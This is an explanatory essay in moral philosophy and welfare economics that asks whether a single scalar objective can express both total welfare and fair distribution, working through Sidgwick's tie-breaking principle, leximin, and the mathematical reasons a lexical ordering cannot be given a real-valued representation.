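# Can one scalar objective capture both total welfare and fair distribution?

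## What it means for one number to express two aims

A scalar objective is a function that assigns each outcome a real number, which its user tries to maximize. The best-known example in ethics is the utilitarian sum of everyone's welfare. Many people who want that sum to be large also want it distributed fairly, so the question is whether one number can express both aims or whether fairness needs its own principle. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher, held that the greatest-happiness principle needs a separate principle of fairness to supplement it. Much of the later work formulates the question precisely enough to settle parts of it mathematically.

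### Lists, totals and orderings

This example has two people, Ruth and Karl, and three outcomes. A welfare list records how well off each person is in an outcome, always in the same order, so (10, 2) means Ruth is at level 10 and Karl is at level 2.

| Outcome | Ruth | Karl | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A and C tie for the highest total welfare, and B has the lowest. C has the highest minimum, meaning the welfare level of whoever is worst off, followed by B and then A. The total and the minimum are both welfare functions, which are scalar objectives whose only input is the list of welfare levels. Other welfare functions take both the total and its distribution into account.

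An ordering is a ranking that is complete (of any two outcomes, one is better or they tie) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A). A function represents an ordering when it gives better outcomes higher numbers and tied outcomes equal numbers. The minimum represents the ordering C, B, A with the numbers 6, 5 and 2, but 3, 2 and 1 would represent it just as well, because representation depends only on the order of the numbers, not the distances between them.

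Under the Pareto principle, if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. C is therefore better than B, since Ruth and Karl each gain a unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this the weak version. They also give a strong version, under which an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. The total satisfies both versions. The minimum satisfies only the weak one, because if Ruth rises from 6 to 9 in outcome C and Karl stays at 6, the minimum is still 6.

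Under the transfer principle, moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, provided that the total stays the same and the two do not change places. For example, moving 4 units from Ruth to Karl in outcome A produces C. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, credits the idea to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton and states it for a list of any length. If person *h* has more than person *l*, a transfer of Δ > 0 from *h* to *l* is an improvement as long as *h* still has at least as much as *l* afterward and nobody else's level changes. The example meets this condition because 10 − 4 ≥ 2 + 4. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, which Adler cites, a series of such transfers can turn any unequal list into a perfectly equal one with the same total. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore prefer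 the equal list to every unequal list with that total. Ranking outcomes by their total alone violates the principle, because A and C have the same total.

Adler defends the transfer principle by building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people have claims to the outcomes that are better for them, and that the claims of the worse off are stronger. Ruth has a claim to A and Karl has a claim to C. Each stands to gain 4 units, so neither claim is stronger because of the size of the gain. Karl's claim is stronger because he is below Ruth in A and only level with her in C.

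A different model of impartiality, which Adler takes from the economist John Harsanyi, gives a different result. In this model, someone chooses between A and C with an even chance of being Ruth or Karl. A offers an expected welfare level of 6 and C offers 6 for certain, so a chooser who cares only about expected welfare is indifferent. Adler replies that this attitude to risk is rationally permitted but not required, and that a framework that does not rank C as more just than A is a poor guide to justice. A convinced utilitarian has little reason to accept this reply, because it assumes that C is more just than A, which is the point in dispute.

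The Pareto and transfer principles together rank C highest, but they don't rank A against B. In going from A to B, Ruth loses 5 units and Karl gains only 3, so the change is neither a Pareto improvement nor a pure transfer. Anyone who holds both aims has to decide whether closing the gap is worth losing 2 units of total welfare.

### What the numbers have to mean

This whole question assumes that welfare can be measured and compared between people. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021), a review essay on the social-welfare-function method in economics, distinguishes the measure that assigns people their welfare numbers from the rule that ranks the resulting lists of numbers. Many measures can carry the same information about welfare, just as miles and kilometres carry the same information about distance, and a ranking should not change with an arbitrary choice among them. One can therefore find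 out how much comparison between people a rule needs by rescaling the numbers and checking whether the ranking changes.

| Change to the numbers | A | B | C | By total | By minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) | A and C tie, then B | C, B, A |
| Multiply Karl's by 10 | (10, 20) | (5, 50) | (6, 60) | C, B, A | A, C, B |
| Add 10 to Karl's | (10, 12) | (5, 15) | (6, 16) | A and C tie, then B | A, C, B |
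| Double everyone's and add 3 | (23, 7) | (13, 13) | (15, 15) | A and C tie, then B | C, B, A |

If units of Karl's welfare can't be compared with units of Ruth's, multiplying his numbers by ten should make no difference, but it overturns both rankings. Adding 10 to his numbers preserves comparisons of gains and losses but not of levels, which is enough to rank by total but not by minimum. Squaring every number in the original lists has the opposite effect, since it preserves the ranking by minimum but breaks the tie between A and C in the total. The transfer principle requires both kinds of comparison, because we have to know that Ruth is better off than Karl and that her loss equals his gain.

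Few rankings are possible without any comparison of welfare between people. Blackorby and Bossert present a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for welfare lists. If a ranking satisfies the weak Pareto principle, never jumps when welfare changes slightly, and uses only each person's own order of better and worse, then it follows one fixed person in every case. In the example, it would follow Ruth's order (A, C, B) or Karl's (C, B, A), whatever happened to the other. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how much each person gains does not help if each person has a separate scale. Any comparison involves two lists, so each person contributes only two numbers, and stretching and shifting a scale can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order.

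Add the demand for impartiality, that (10, 2) and (2, 10) are equally good, and no ordering survives. With two people the contradiction takes a few lines:

- By impartiality (1, 2) and (2, 1) tie.
- Without comparisons, the only usable fact about this pair is that Ruth does better in (2, 1) and Karl does better in (1, 2). Every pair of lists with that pattern must therefore tie as well.
- So (1, 4) ties with (2, 1), and (1, 4) also ties with (3, 2).
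- By transitivity (2, 1) ties with (3, 2), although both people are better off in (3, 2).

Economists have tried to do without comparisons of utility between persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the "new" welfare economists of the 1930s gave up these comparisons and relied on the Pareto principle, which does not rank most public policies because most policies hurt somebody. Nicholas Kaldor then proposed to count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. The encyclopedia's objection seems decisive. The test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because everyone gains and the Pareto principle is enough, and if they don't pay, the possibility of compensation does not help the losers. The test can also rank each of two options above the other under plausible ways of working out the compensation.

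Whether people can make these comparisons is partly an empirical question. In 2025 work on its recommendations for measuring subjective well-being, the OECD reports a research consensus that survey answers about well-being are meaningful for policy, though critics disagree. It also discusses ways to handle differences in how people use answer scales. This gives some support for rough comparison, but it falls well short of showing that one person's gain of 4 units can exactly match another's loss, which the transfer principle requires.

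Welfare may also not be the kind of quantity that has a total. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, is unsure whether it is more like length or more like temperature. Adding two lengths corresponds to laying rods end to end, but two rooms at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. This uncertainty does not affect comparisons of A, B and C, because the same two people exist in all three and one can add their gains and losses without adding their levels. From A to B, Ruth loses 5 and Karl gains 3, so the net change is −2 wherever the zero of the scale lies. Comparing totals between populations of different sizes would require a true zero, a level at which a life contains no welfare on balance.

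### Fair shares of welfare and of other things

A fair distribution of welfare is not the same as a fair distribution of money or goods. Suppose a unit of welfare costs Ruth 1 unit of money and costs Karl, who has an expensive illness, 3 units. Splitting 24 units of money equally gives them the welfare list (12, 4). Equal welfare, (6, 6), requires giving Karl 18 units of money and Ruth 6.

The confusion can also make the total look more egalitarian than it is. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of their income. Total welfare is 10 with incomes of 100 and 0, and about 14.1 with incomes of 50 and 50, so someone who wants only the largest total will equalise the incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the empirical fact that extra money does less for people who already have a lot of it, not to an aversion to unequal welfare. Utilitarians sometimes answer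 worries about distribution by pointing to this effect. The effect is real, but it doesn't bear on the choice between A and C, because those numbers already measure welfare.

Economists who study inequality usually apply the transfer principle to income. Adler applies it to well-being, and warns that applying it to some other goods conflicts with the Pareto principle. He also restricts it to cases where the two people have been equally prudent, which brings in ideas of fairness other than equality. If Karl is at level 2 because he was born ill, outcome A looks unfair, but many people would judge it differently if he had gambled away what he had. Luck egalitarian philosophers build their theories on that contrast between circumstance and choice. Others, such as Harry Frankfurt, hold that what matters is whether people have enough. If the threshold is 4, A is objectionable on this view, but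 B and C are not.

A welfare list leaves out how Karl came to be at level 2, so (10, 2) is the same list in either case. Blackorby and Bossert defend ranking outcomes by welfare alone. They use the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that one outcome should count as better than another only if it is better for at least one person, because otherwise society may make empty gestures that benefit nobody. This argument counts against sacrificing welfare to an abstract pattern, but it is weaker against the view that desert or past conduct bears on who should get a benefit when somebody will get one anyway. A scalar objective could in principle take such facts as inputs, though a welfare function cannot. When welfare lists are the only input, "fair distribution" can only mean smaller gaps in welfare or more welfare for those who have least.

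### Three questions in one

Even in this narrower sense, asking whether one number can express both aims runs together three questions.

The most permissive version of the question is whether any scalar objective responds to both the total and the distribution of welfare. Such an objective would rise when everyone gains, and also when welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one with the total unchanged. It would have to rank C above both A and B, but could rank A and B in either order.

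A stricter question is whether any function represents an ordering that somebody already holds. Suppose a person ranks outcomes by total and looks at the minimum only when totals tie. This ranks the three outcomes C, A, B, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent that order. But the person's rule covers every pair of welfare levels, including fractional ones, and a function represents the rule only if it matches every one of those comparisons. An objective may respond to both aims and still not match the person's ordering.

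One kind of objective assigns a reward to each step of a process, adds the rewards over time and averages over chance. If A occurs on one day and its mirror image, (2, 10), on the next, and daily welfare adds up, Ruth and Karl each end with 12, as they would after two days of C. But if each day's reward is the lower of their two welfare levels that day, the alternating days earn 2 + 2 = 4 and the two days of C earn 6 + 6 = 12. Whether that difference is a mistake depends on whether fairness applies to days or to whole lives, and a different daily reward might treat the two courses alike.

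Even if some objective responds to both total welfare and fair distribution, a function may not be able to represent every ordering based on two principles, and step-by-step rewards may not be able to do the same.

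## Sidgwick's case for a second principle

In a single paragraph of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argues that utilitarianism needs a principle of distribution. The paragraph ends a section on the meaning of utilitarianism, on pages 416 and 417 of the seventh edition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, the book first appeared in 1874, reached its seventh edition in 1907, and set the agenda for most twentieth-century debates between utilitarians and their critics.

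Before he reaches the paragraph, Sidgwick defines most of what he means by "greatest happiness". It is the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, counting the pleasure of every being that can feel. To compare populations of different sizes, the utilitarian multiplies the number of people by their average happiness and prefers the higher product. A hundred people at an average of 10 make 1,000, and 150 people at an average of 8 make 1,200, so the second population is better even though its average is lower. This leaves open the choice between outcomes with the same number of people and the same total, such as A, where Ruth is at 10 and Karl at 2, and C, where both are at 6.

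### The argument step by step

The paragraph contains four steps:

1. The same quantity of happiness can go to the same number of people in many different distributions.
2. A criterion of right conduct should be as complete as possible, so it should tell us which of these distributions to prefer.
3. The principle of greatest happiness does not tell us.
4. Utilitarians must therefore supplement it with "some principle of Just or Right distribution".

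The first step is arithmetic, since two people can share 12 units as (12, 0), (10, 2), (6, 6) and so on. The third step follows from the principle, which measures only the total.

A critic can more easily reject the second step. Ranking outcomes by their total already gives a complete ordering, in which A and C tie, so a critic can answer the question by saying that neither distribution is preferable. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, finds this view in G. E. Moore, whom Sidgwick taught at Cambridge. Moore calls an action right if no alternative would produce more good, and a duty only if it would produce more good than every alternative. On his view, someone choosing between A and C has a duty to bring about one of them but may choose either, so he needs no further principle.

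Sidgwick wants a criterion that leaves as few ties as possible, and his stated reason is practical.

### Exact ties and apparent ties

For Sidgwick, the question matters in practice because estimates of happiness are rough, so there may often be "no cognisable difference" between two totals. He admits that it may seem idle, since people who could calculate all the consequences of their actions with mathematical precision would probably never find two options with exactly equal surpluses of pleasure. But suppose a council is choosing between a library and a clinic, and its best estimates of the happiness each would produce are 1,000 and 1,050 units, with a margin of error of 200 either way. The council has no clear reason to prefer the clinic on these figures, so it would help to know whether one way of spreading the benefit is better than another.

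This makes the second principle useful, but it also changes what the principle says. An undetectable difference is not the same as an exact tie, because undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one. Suppose nobody can detect a difference in total welfare of less than 1 unit. The rule is to choose the higher total when the difference is detectable, and the more equal outcome when it isn't.

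| Outcome | Ruth | Karl | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| E | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0 |

The rule ranks D above A because their totals differ by only 0.6 and D is more equal. It ranks E above D for the same reason. But it ranks A above E because A's total is higher by 1.2, a detectable difference. These rankings form a cycle, so the rule is not an ordering and no scalar objective can represent it.

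An earlier remark in the same section suggests a way out. Sidgwick says that the roughness of practical calculations is no excuse for making them less accurate than the case allows, and that it helps to keep in mind the calculation one would make with perfect information. On that view, the outcome with the larger exact total is better, and equality decides only between outcomes whose totals are exactly equal. When information is poor, equality is a rule of thumb for a single decision. Following it over several decisions can still lead back to the starting point, but this no longer implies that the outcomes themselves have no consistent order. The rest of this section treats the second principle as a rule for exact ties unless otherwise noted.

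### From equal treatment to equal happiness

According to Sidgwick, most utilitarians have tacitly or openly adopted "pure equality" as their principle of distribution. He finds it in Jeremy Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one". To him, equality seems to be the only principle that needs no special justification, since it must be reasonable to treat one man like any other when there is no apparent reason to treat him differently.

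Bentham's dictum does not obviously support this. It can mean that a unit of happiness counts the same in the total whoever enjoys it, which is already true of the utilitarian sum. Ruth's 10 and Karl's 2 count in full in outcome A, as do their two 6s in outcome C. The dictum favours C only if it is read as a rule about the shares people end up with, and a utilitarian can accept the first reading without accepting this one.

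The claim about equal treatment rests on an earlier chapter, in which Sidgwick looks for self-evident moral principles. One is that the mere fact that two people are different individuals cannot make it right for one to treat the other in a way that would be wrong if their positions were reversed. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must give a reasonable ground for it. Sidgwick says that this principle gives incomplete guidance, and that it only puts the burden of proof on the person who treats others as he would not want them to treat him. Skelton (2008), in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, interprets it as a demand for consistency, which excludes appeals to proper names, places or the bare fact that two people are distinct.

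In the case of Ruth and Karl, the principle rules out preferring (10, 2) to (2, 10) merely because the 10 goes to Ruth. It does not rule out regarding (10, 2), (2, 10) and (6, 6) as equally good, or tossing a coin to decide who gets the 10. In a 2019 chapter, Skelton mentions the coin toss as a rival to equality, drawing on the philosopher James Wallace. The toss gives both people the same chance and favours neither, but one ends up far happier than the other.

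The argument therefore also needs the premise that leaving one person happier than another for no reason is itself a way of treating them differently. This is plausible when somebody hands out happiness directly, as a parent does with treats, but less so when Ruth is cheerful by temperament and Karl is gloomy. A government that gives them the same schools, hospitals and pensions treats them alike by most standards, even though their happiness levels may still be (10, 2).

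Skelton suggests that Sidgwick could rely instead on another of his self-evident principles, that the good of one individual is no more important than the good of any other, unless more good is likely in one case than in the other. In a tie there is no such difference, so the principle seems to call for equal concern. This would also explain why equality applies only to ties. But equal concern doesn't establish that C is better than A. If a unit of good matters exactly as much in Karl's life as in Ruth's, then moving 4 units from her to him leaves the outcome equally good, as Moore holds.

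Pure equality also doesn't always determine which distribution to choose when there are more than two people. If three people share 12 units, (4, 4, 4) is clearly the most equal distribution. But suppose the only options are (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7). The worst-off person has more in the second, while the two worst-off people together have 6 in the first and only 5 in the second. Either could reasonably be called more equal, and Sidgwick's paragraph gives no measure of inequality to decide between them.

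### Desert and the rest of justice

Equality is only a small part of what Sidgwick means by justice. In Book III of the *Methods*, where he examines ordinary moral opinion, he writes that just distribution excludes only arbitrary inequality. Beyond equality and impartiality, the chief element of ideal justice is that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they deserve. He describes this as gratitude made universal. A person who receives a benefit ought to repay it, and by extension good deeds in general ought to be rewarded.

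Sidgwick then asks what makes people deserve reward. Results depend partly on luck and inborn talent. Good character depends partly on inheritance, parents and teachers. That leaves voluntary effort, but a determinist will say that even effort has causes outside the person's control. Sidgwick concludes that, if so, ideal justice would seem to require that all men enjoy equal amounts of happiness. But it would then be hard to explain why men should be happier than other animals, and he expects common sense to abandon the pursuit of ideal justice at this "precipice of paradox". As in the argument about ties, equality is what remains when every reason for treating people differently has gone.

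Sidgwick also finds no workable measure of desert. Market prices fail because a monopolist can raise the price of his services by supplying less, and nobody thinks he deserves more for it. An eager worker also bargains less successfully than a reluctant one, though it would be odd to say that his eagerness lowers his desert. Expert judges would do little better, because they would have to divide the credit for a joint product between the person who designed it and the people who made it. Sidgwick gives up trying to reward services exactly by their worth, and asks instead what reward will get a service provided and whether the rest of society gains more from the service than the reward costs.

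In Book IV, Sidgwick puts this into utilitarian terms. Rewarding conduct that produces happiness encourages more of that conduct, and the right size of the reward depends partly on how hard the conduct is to induce. If desert is irrelevant, or nobody can take it into account in practice, he says that common sense falls back on simple equality. He thinks a utilitarian will reasonably do the same, because any other distribution would be arbitrary. When different parts of justice conflict, the utilitarian treats them as signs of different kinds of benefit and chooses the greatest benefit overall.

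It is unclear what this implies if Ruth has worked hard, Karl has been idle, and A and C have equal totals. Most people would see Ruth's work as a reason to prefer A. A strict utilitarian has already counted the good effects of rewarding her in the total, and has no separate reason to favour her. In his paragraph, Sidgwick allows inequality when there is an apparent reason for it, but he does not say whether past conduct can still be such a reason when the totals are equal.

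### Happiness and the means to happiness

In a footnote to the paragraph, Sidgwick limits the principle of equality to happiness itself, excluding the means to it, such as money. He thinks it follows obviously from utilitarianism that the means should go to whichever people would yield the most happiness overall, however unequal the resulting shares of the means.

The inequality can be very large. Suppose Ruth and Karl share 100 units of income. Karl's happiness is the square root of his income, and Ruth's is three times the square root of hers, because she enjoys everything more.

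| Ruth's income | Karl's income | Ruth's happiness | Karl's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 |

Total happiness is highest when Ruth has nine times Karl's income, which also makes her nine times as happy. Equalizing their incomes lowers the total by about 3.3 units, and equalizing their happiness lowers it by about 12.6. Karl gets less happiness than Ruth from the same income, and maximizing the total also gives him less income.

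The economist Francis Edgeworth proved the general result in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He says that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from the same means, and also more additional pleasure from the same increase in means. He assumes that pleasure is measurable and that each further unit of means adds less pleasure than the one before. He first gives everyone enough to reach the zero point of happiness, then hands out the rest in small portions. The first portion goes to someone with the highest capacity, who will get the most pleasure from it. The next goes to another person with the highest capacity, because the first would get less from a second portion. When a further portion would add more pleasure for someone in the next most capable group, that group begins to receive portions too.

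People of equal capacity therefore receive equal means, and people of greater capacity receive more. At the best distribution, one more unit of means would add the same amount of pleasure whoever received it. In the example, an extra unit of income adds about 0.16 units of happiness for both Ruth at 90 and Karl at 10. Edgeworth allows an exception for extreme scarcity. If having nothing brings unlimited pain, the best distribution becomes more equal as the supply shrinks, so that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should receive equal amounts.

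The proof is sound if one accepts its assumptions, but Edgeworth's use of it is much weaker. He thinks that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution and civilisation, and suggests that supposed differences in capacity give a utilitarian ground for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He warns that the principle of counting every man and woman for one "should be very cautiously applied" until a science of measuring pleasure exists, and is more inclined to give extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness than to approve equal suffrage. He has no measurements to support these rankings of classes and sexes, and concedes that some of his applications depend on supposed differences.

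Sidgwick accepts a mild version of the same idea, which he calls "fitness". He writes that nobody would allot pictures to a blind man, and that we would probably think it fitting for artists to have larger shares of wealth than mechanics, even if the artists are no more deserving. He suspects that fitness is a utilitarian principle that limits justice rather than a part of justice itself.

In Edgeworth's problem, the second principle isn't needed to choose the best division. Each further unit of income adds less happiness than the last, so exactly one division of the 100 units gives the highest total. If each unit of income instead gave one unit of happiness to whoever received it, every division would produce the same total, and the choice would depend entirely on equality.

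Equality would have slightly more influence if happiness could only be estimated roughly. Moving from incomes of 90 and 10 to 80 and 20 lowers total happiness by about 1 per cent, from 31.6 to 31.3. Someone who could not detect so small a difference would choose the more equal incomes, because they make Ruth and Karl more equally happy. That choice is still far from equal happiness, or even equal incomes.

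### A tie-breaker or a weight

There are two ways to combine equality with the total. One is to use equality as a tie-breaker, so that it matters only between outcomes with the same total. The other is to give it a weight, so that a large enough gain in equality can make up for a loss of happiness. The tie-breaker ranks C first, A second and B last. Ruth and Karl are both at 5 in B, but it comes last because its total is lower.

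The weight reading does not rank the outcomes until one decides how much equality is worth. Suppose an outcome's score is its total minus a fraction *w* of the gap between the two people. A scores 12 − 8*w*, B scores 10 and C scores 12. C comes first for any positive *w*, but B ranks above A only when *w* is greater than ¼.

Sidgwick's text supports reading equality as a tie-breaker. He asks about different distributions of "a given quantum of happiness", and he recommends equality when two totals show no recognisable difference. His justification for equality also requires that there be no apparent reason to treat people differently. For a utilitarian, a greater total is such a reason, so the justification does not extend to choosing B over A. In the footnote he accepts any inequality of means that raises total happiness, and in Book IV he settles conflicts within justice by the greater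 benefit. Skelton also finds in Sidgwick's later lectures the principle that "the greater quantum of pleasure is to be preferred to the less", with no exception for unequal distributions.

Some passages support a larger role for equality than breaking ties. The phrase "Just or Right distribution" suggests an independent principle, and the remarks on determinism call equal happiness ideally just without restricting the claim to ties. But those remarks analyze common opinion, and Sidgwick treats their conclusion as a paradox. They do not show that he would give up any total happiness for equality. Even exact tie-breaking can be impossible to represent with a single number, for mathematical reasons that do not depend on how one reads Sidgwick.

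Skelton also reads the paragraph as a rule for ties. He compares three people at (6, 6, 6) with the same three at (14, 2, 2), both totalling 18, and says that for Sidgwick the first is better and we ought to produce it. He then raises the worry that a theory with two principles is pluralist and that the principles might conflict. Confining equality to ties prevents the conflict, but Wallace calls the restriction "arbitrary and doubtful". If equal happiness matters enough to decide between two outcomes that total 18, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing when the unequal outcome totals 18.01.

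Besides the appeal to equal concern, Skelton offers two replies on Sidgwick's behalf. Inequality tends to reduce happiness in practice, so a utilitarian has grounds to favour equality, and not only when totals are tied. A utilitarian must also start from the morality that people already have, which includes equal treatment. Both replies rest on total happiness. They justify a habit of equal treatment, but give no reason to prefer C to A once the numbers include all effects on happiness.

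Rawls describes a version of utilitarianism without the second principle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* quotes his formulation that a society is just when its major institutions achieve the greatest net balance of satisfaction, summed over all its members. If A and C are the best outcomes available, both are just by that standard. Sidgwick's tie-breaker adds only a preference for C.

Many critics think this gives too little weight to justice. *The Equality Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes the view that total well-being is not all that matters and that equality gives us a reason to choose a more equal outcome even if its total is smaller. The tie-breaker does not meet this objection, because it ranks (12.01, 0) above (6, 6). Karl loses all his happiness to raise the total by one hundredth of a unit.

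A defender can reply that such cases rarely arise. Sidgwick observes that people dislike being inferior to others, especially when the inferiority seems unreasonable, so equal shares of the means of happiness tend to produce more happiness overall. If Karl resents his position, his resentment lowers his own level and therefore the total, and (6, 6) may well have the higher total. But the list (12.01, 0) is supposed to include those feelings already. Anyone who still thinks (6, 6) is better must give equality some weight against the total and say how much happiness is worth giving up for it.

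## Why a tie-breaking principle resists a single number

Sidgwick's rule, read as a tie-breaker, ranks outcomes by total welfare and uses equality only when two totals are exactly the same. This is a case of lexical priority, named after the way dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. For two people, the gap between their welfare levels can measure inequality. At any given total, a smaller gap means a higher minimum, so breaking ties by the minimum gives the same ranking.

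The rule ranks C = (6, 6) first, A = (10, 2) second and B = (5, 5) last, and its ordering of all welfare lists is complete and transitive. But if welfare varies continuously, no scalar function represents the whole ordering.

### The proof

Suppose that some function *f* does represent the rule. It is enough to look at totals between 10 and 12.

1. For each total *t*, take the equal list (*t*/2, *t*/2) and the unequal list (*t*/2 + 1, *t*/2 − 1). When *t* is 12, these are (6, 6) and (7, 5).
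2. The rule prefers the equal list, so *f* gives it a higher score. The two scores are the ends of an interval on the number line.
3. At any larger total, even the unequal list beats the equal list at *t*, because the total decides first. The interval for the larger total therefore lies entirely above the interval for *t*, and no two intervals overlap.
4. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from inside each interval. Different totals then have different fractions.
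5. There are more totals between 10 and 12 than there are fractions, so this is impossible, and *f* cannot exist.

The last step relies on Georg Cantor's discovery that the fractions are countable, meaning one can write them all in a single endless list, but the real numbers between 10 and 12 are not. Given any list of these real numbers, one can construct a missing one that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on.

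The proof assumes only that *f* represents the rule, so *f* may be discontinuous or impossible to compute. The size of the inequality doesn't matter, since the first step works even if the gap in the unequal lists is only a millionth. The argument also extends to larger populations and to any measure of inequality that rates an equal list as better than an unequal one with the same total.

Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, gave the general result that pairs of quantities in dictionary order, here the total and then the gap, cannot be matched with single numbers in a way that preserves the order. Each total would need its own stretch of the number line, but there are uncountably many possible totals and the line has room for only countably many separate stretches. The obstacle is the order and not the number of pairs, since a square and a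 line contain equally many points, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

The plain total still captures part of the ranking. The rule always ranks an outcome with a higher total above one with a lower total, but it also ranks C above A, though their totals are equal. In *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, Hammond (2021) calls a function like this a "one-way representation", meaning that an increase in the function guarantees an improvement, but an improvement may not require an increase. He corrects a 1980 theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts, which derives a continuous function of this kind from several conditions, including the weak Pareto principle. Hammond gives a counterexample showing that Roberts's continuity condition was too weak, and proves the result with a slightly stronger one. Even the corrected theorem leaves open how a ranking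 treats outcomes with equal scores, which is where Sidgwick's second principle applies.

### Leximin

The same problem affects leximin, a refinement of ranking by the minimum. It compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the next worst-off if those tie, and so on. For example, it ranks (2, 5, 9) above (2, 4, 20) because the lowest levels tie at 2 and the next lowest level is higher in the first outcome, at 5 rather than 4.

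Leximin satisfies the strong Pareto principle and the transfer principle, but no real-valued function can represent it when welfare is continuous. For each level *m*, the list (*m*, *m* + 1) is better than (*m*, *m*), so the scores that such a function gave the two lists would bound an interval. Any equal list at a higher level is better than both, so the intervals for different levels would not overlap, and the proof continues as before.

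Leximin ranks (5, 5) above (1,000, 4.99), whereas Sidgwick's rule, which puts the total first, does the reverse. The obstacle arises whenever a continuously varying quantity has absolute priority and another consideration breaks its ties, whether or not that quantity is the total.

### When a single score exists

If totals are always whole numbers, we can represent Sidgwick's rule by scoring each outcome as its total minus *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the welfare gap between the two people.

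| Outcome | Total | Gap | Amount subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A | 12 | 8 | 8/9 | 11.11 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The amount subtracted, *g*/(1 + *g*), grows with the gap *g* but never reaches 1, so it can separate outcomes with the same total without overturning a difference of a whole unit. If totals come in hundredths, subtracting one hundredth of that amount works for the same reason. The penalty has to stay smaller than the step between totals, so it must shrink as the steps become finer, and on a continuous scale no positive penalty is small enough.

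Whole numbers are only one example. The psychologist Amos Tversky notes in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that a transitive ranking always has a numerical scale if the set of alternatives is finite or countable. One way to construct the scale is to list the outcomes and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Each outcome's score is the sum of the weights of all the outcomes worse than it. For the list A, B, C, Sidgwick's rule ranks B worst and C best, so B scores 0, A scores 1/4 and C scores 3/4. A better outcome always scores higher because its score includes every weight in the worse outcome's score, plus the worse outcome's own weight.

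This covers welfare levels that are fractions, however fine, but such a score is of little use except for ranking, because it depends on the arbitrary order of the list and the distances between scores mean nothing. The score also has to jump at (6, 6), which scores above A. Every list with a total below 12 must score lower than A, including equal lists that fall just short of (6, 6).

### A small weight on equality

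A more practical approach is to reuse the weighted score, the total minus a fraction *w* of the gap, with a very small *w*. Setting *w* to 0.01 ranks C, A and B in the right order. But (12.01, 0) then scores about 11.89 and (6, 6) scores 12, so the formula ranks (12.01, 0) lower, while Sidgwick's rule ranks it higher.

Making *w* smaller does not solve the problem, because for any positive *w*, the list (12 + *w*, 0) has a higher total than (6, 6) but a lower score. For any given pair of outcomes, a small enough weight gives the same ranking as the rule, but no single weight does so for all pairs.

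The weighted approximation loses the absolute priority of the total. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate a similar loss with a traveller who wants a short path to a target but must cross or avoid a dangerous region. If he minimizes distance plus a weighted penalty for danger, he goes through part of the region because the shorter distance outweighs the penalty. If he minimizes danger first and distance second, he goes around it. Whether the weighted answer is worse depends on whether any trade between the two aims is acceptable. Between (12.01, 0) and (6, 6), the original rule picks the first for its slightly higher total, but many people would prefer the approximation, which picks the second.

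### Differences too small to notice

The threshold version of Sidgwick's rule, which lets equality decide whenever the difference in total is too small to notice, fails instead because it can rank outcomes in a cycle, as with A, D and E earlier. The three outcomes below form another cycle if differences of 1 unit or less go unnoticed.

| Outcome | Ruth | Karl | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
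| X | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Z | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The principle ranks X above Y and Y above Z on equality, but Z above X on total welfare. These rankings form a cycle, so there is no consistent ordering for a number to represent. The proof above concerned a consistent ordering with too many separate levels.

Tversky calls rules of this kind "lexicographic semiorders". In his example, an employer cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky grants that the rule is appealing when information about the more important quality is noisy, but shows that it produces the same cycle.

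Tversky also tested whether people follow such rules, by having students choose between gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances as sectors of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Of 18 students, 8 tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky invited these 8 back for five weekly sessions, and the majority choices of 6 of them formed cycles. Because he selected participants in this way, the experiment can show that some people choose in cycles, but not how common this is.

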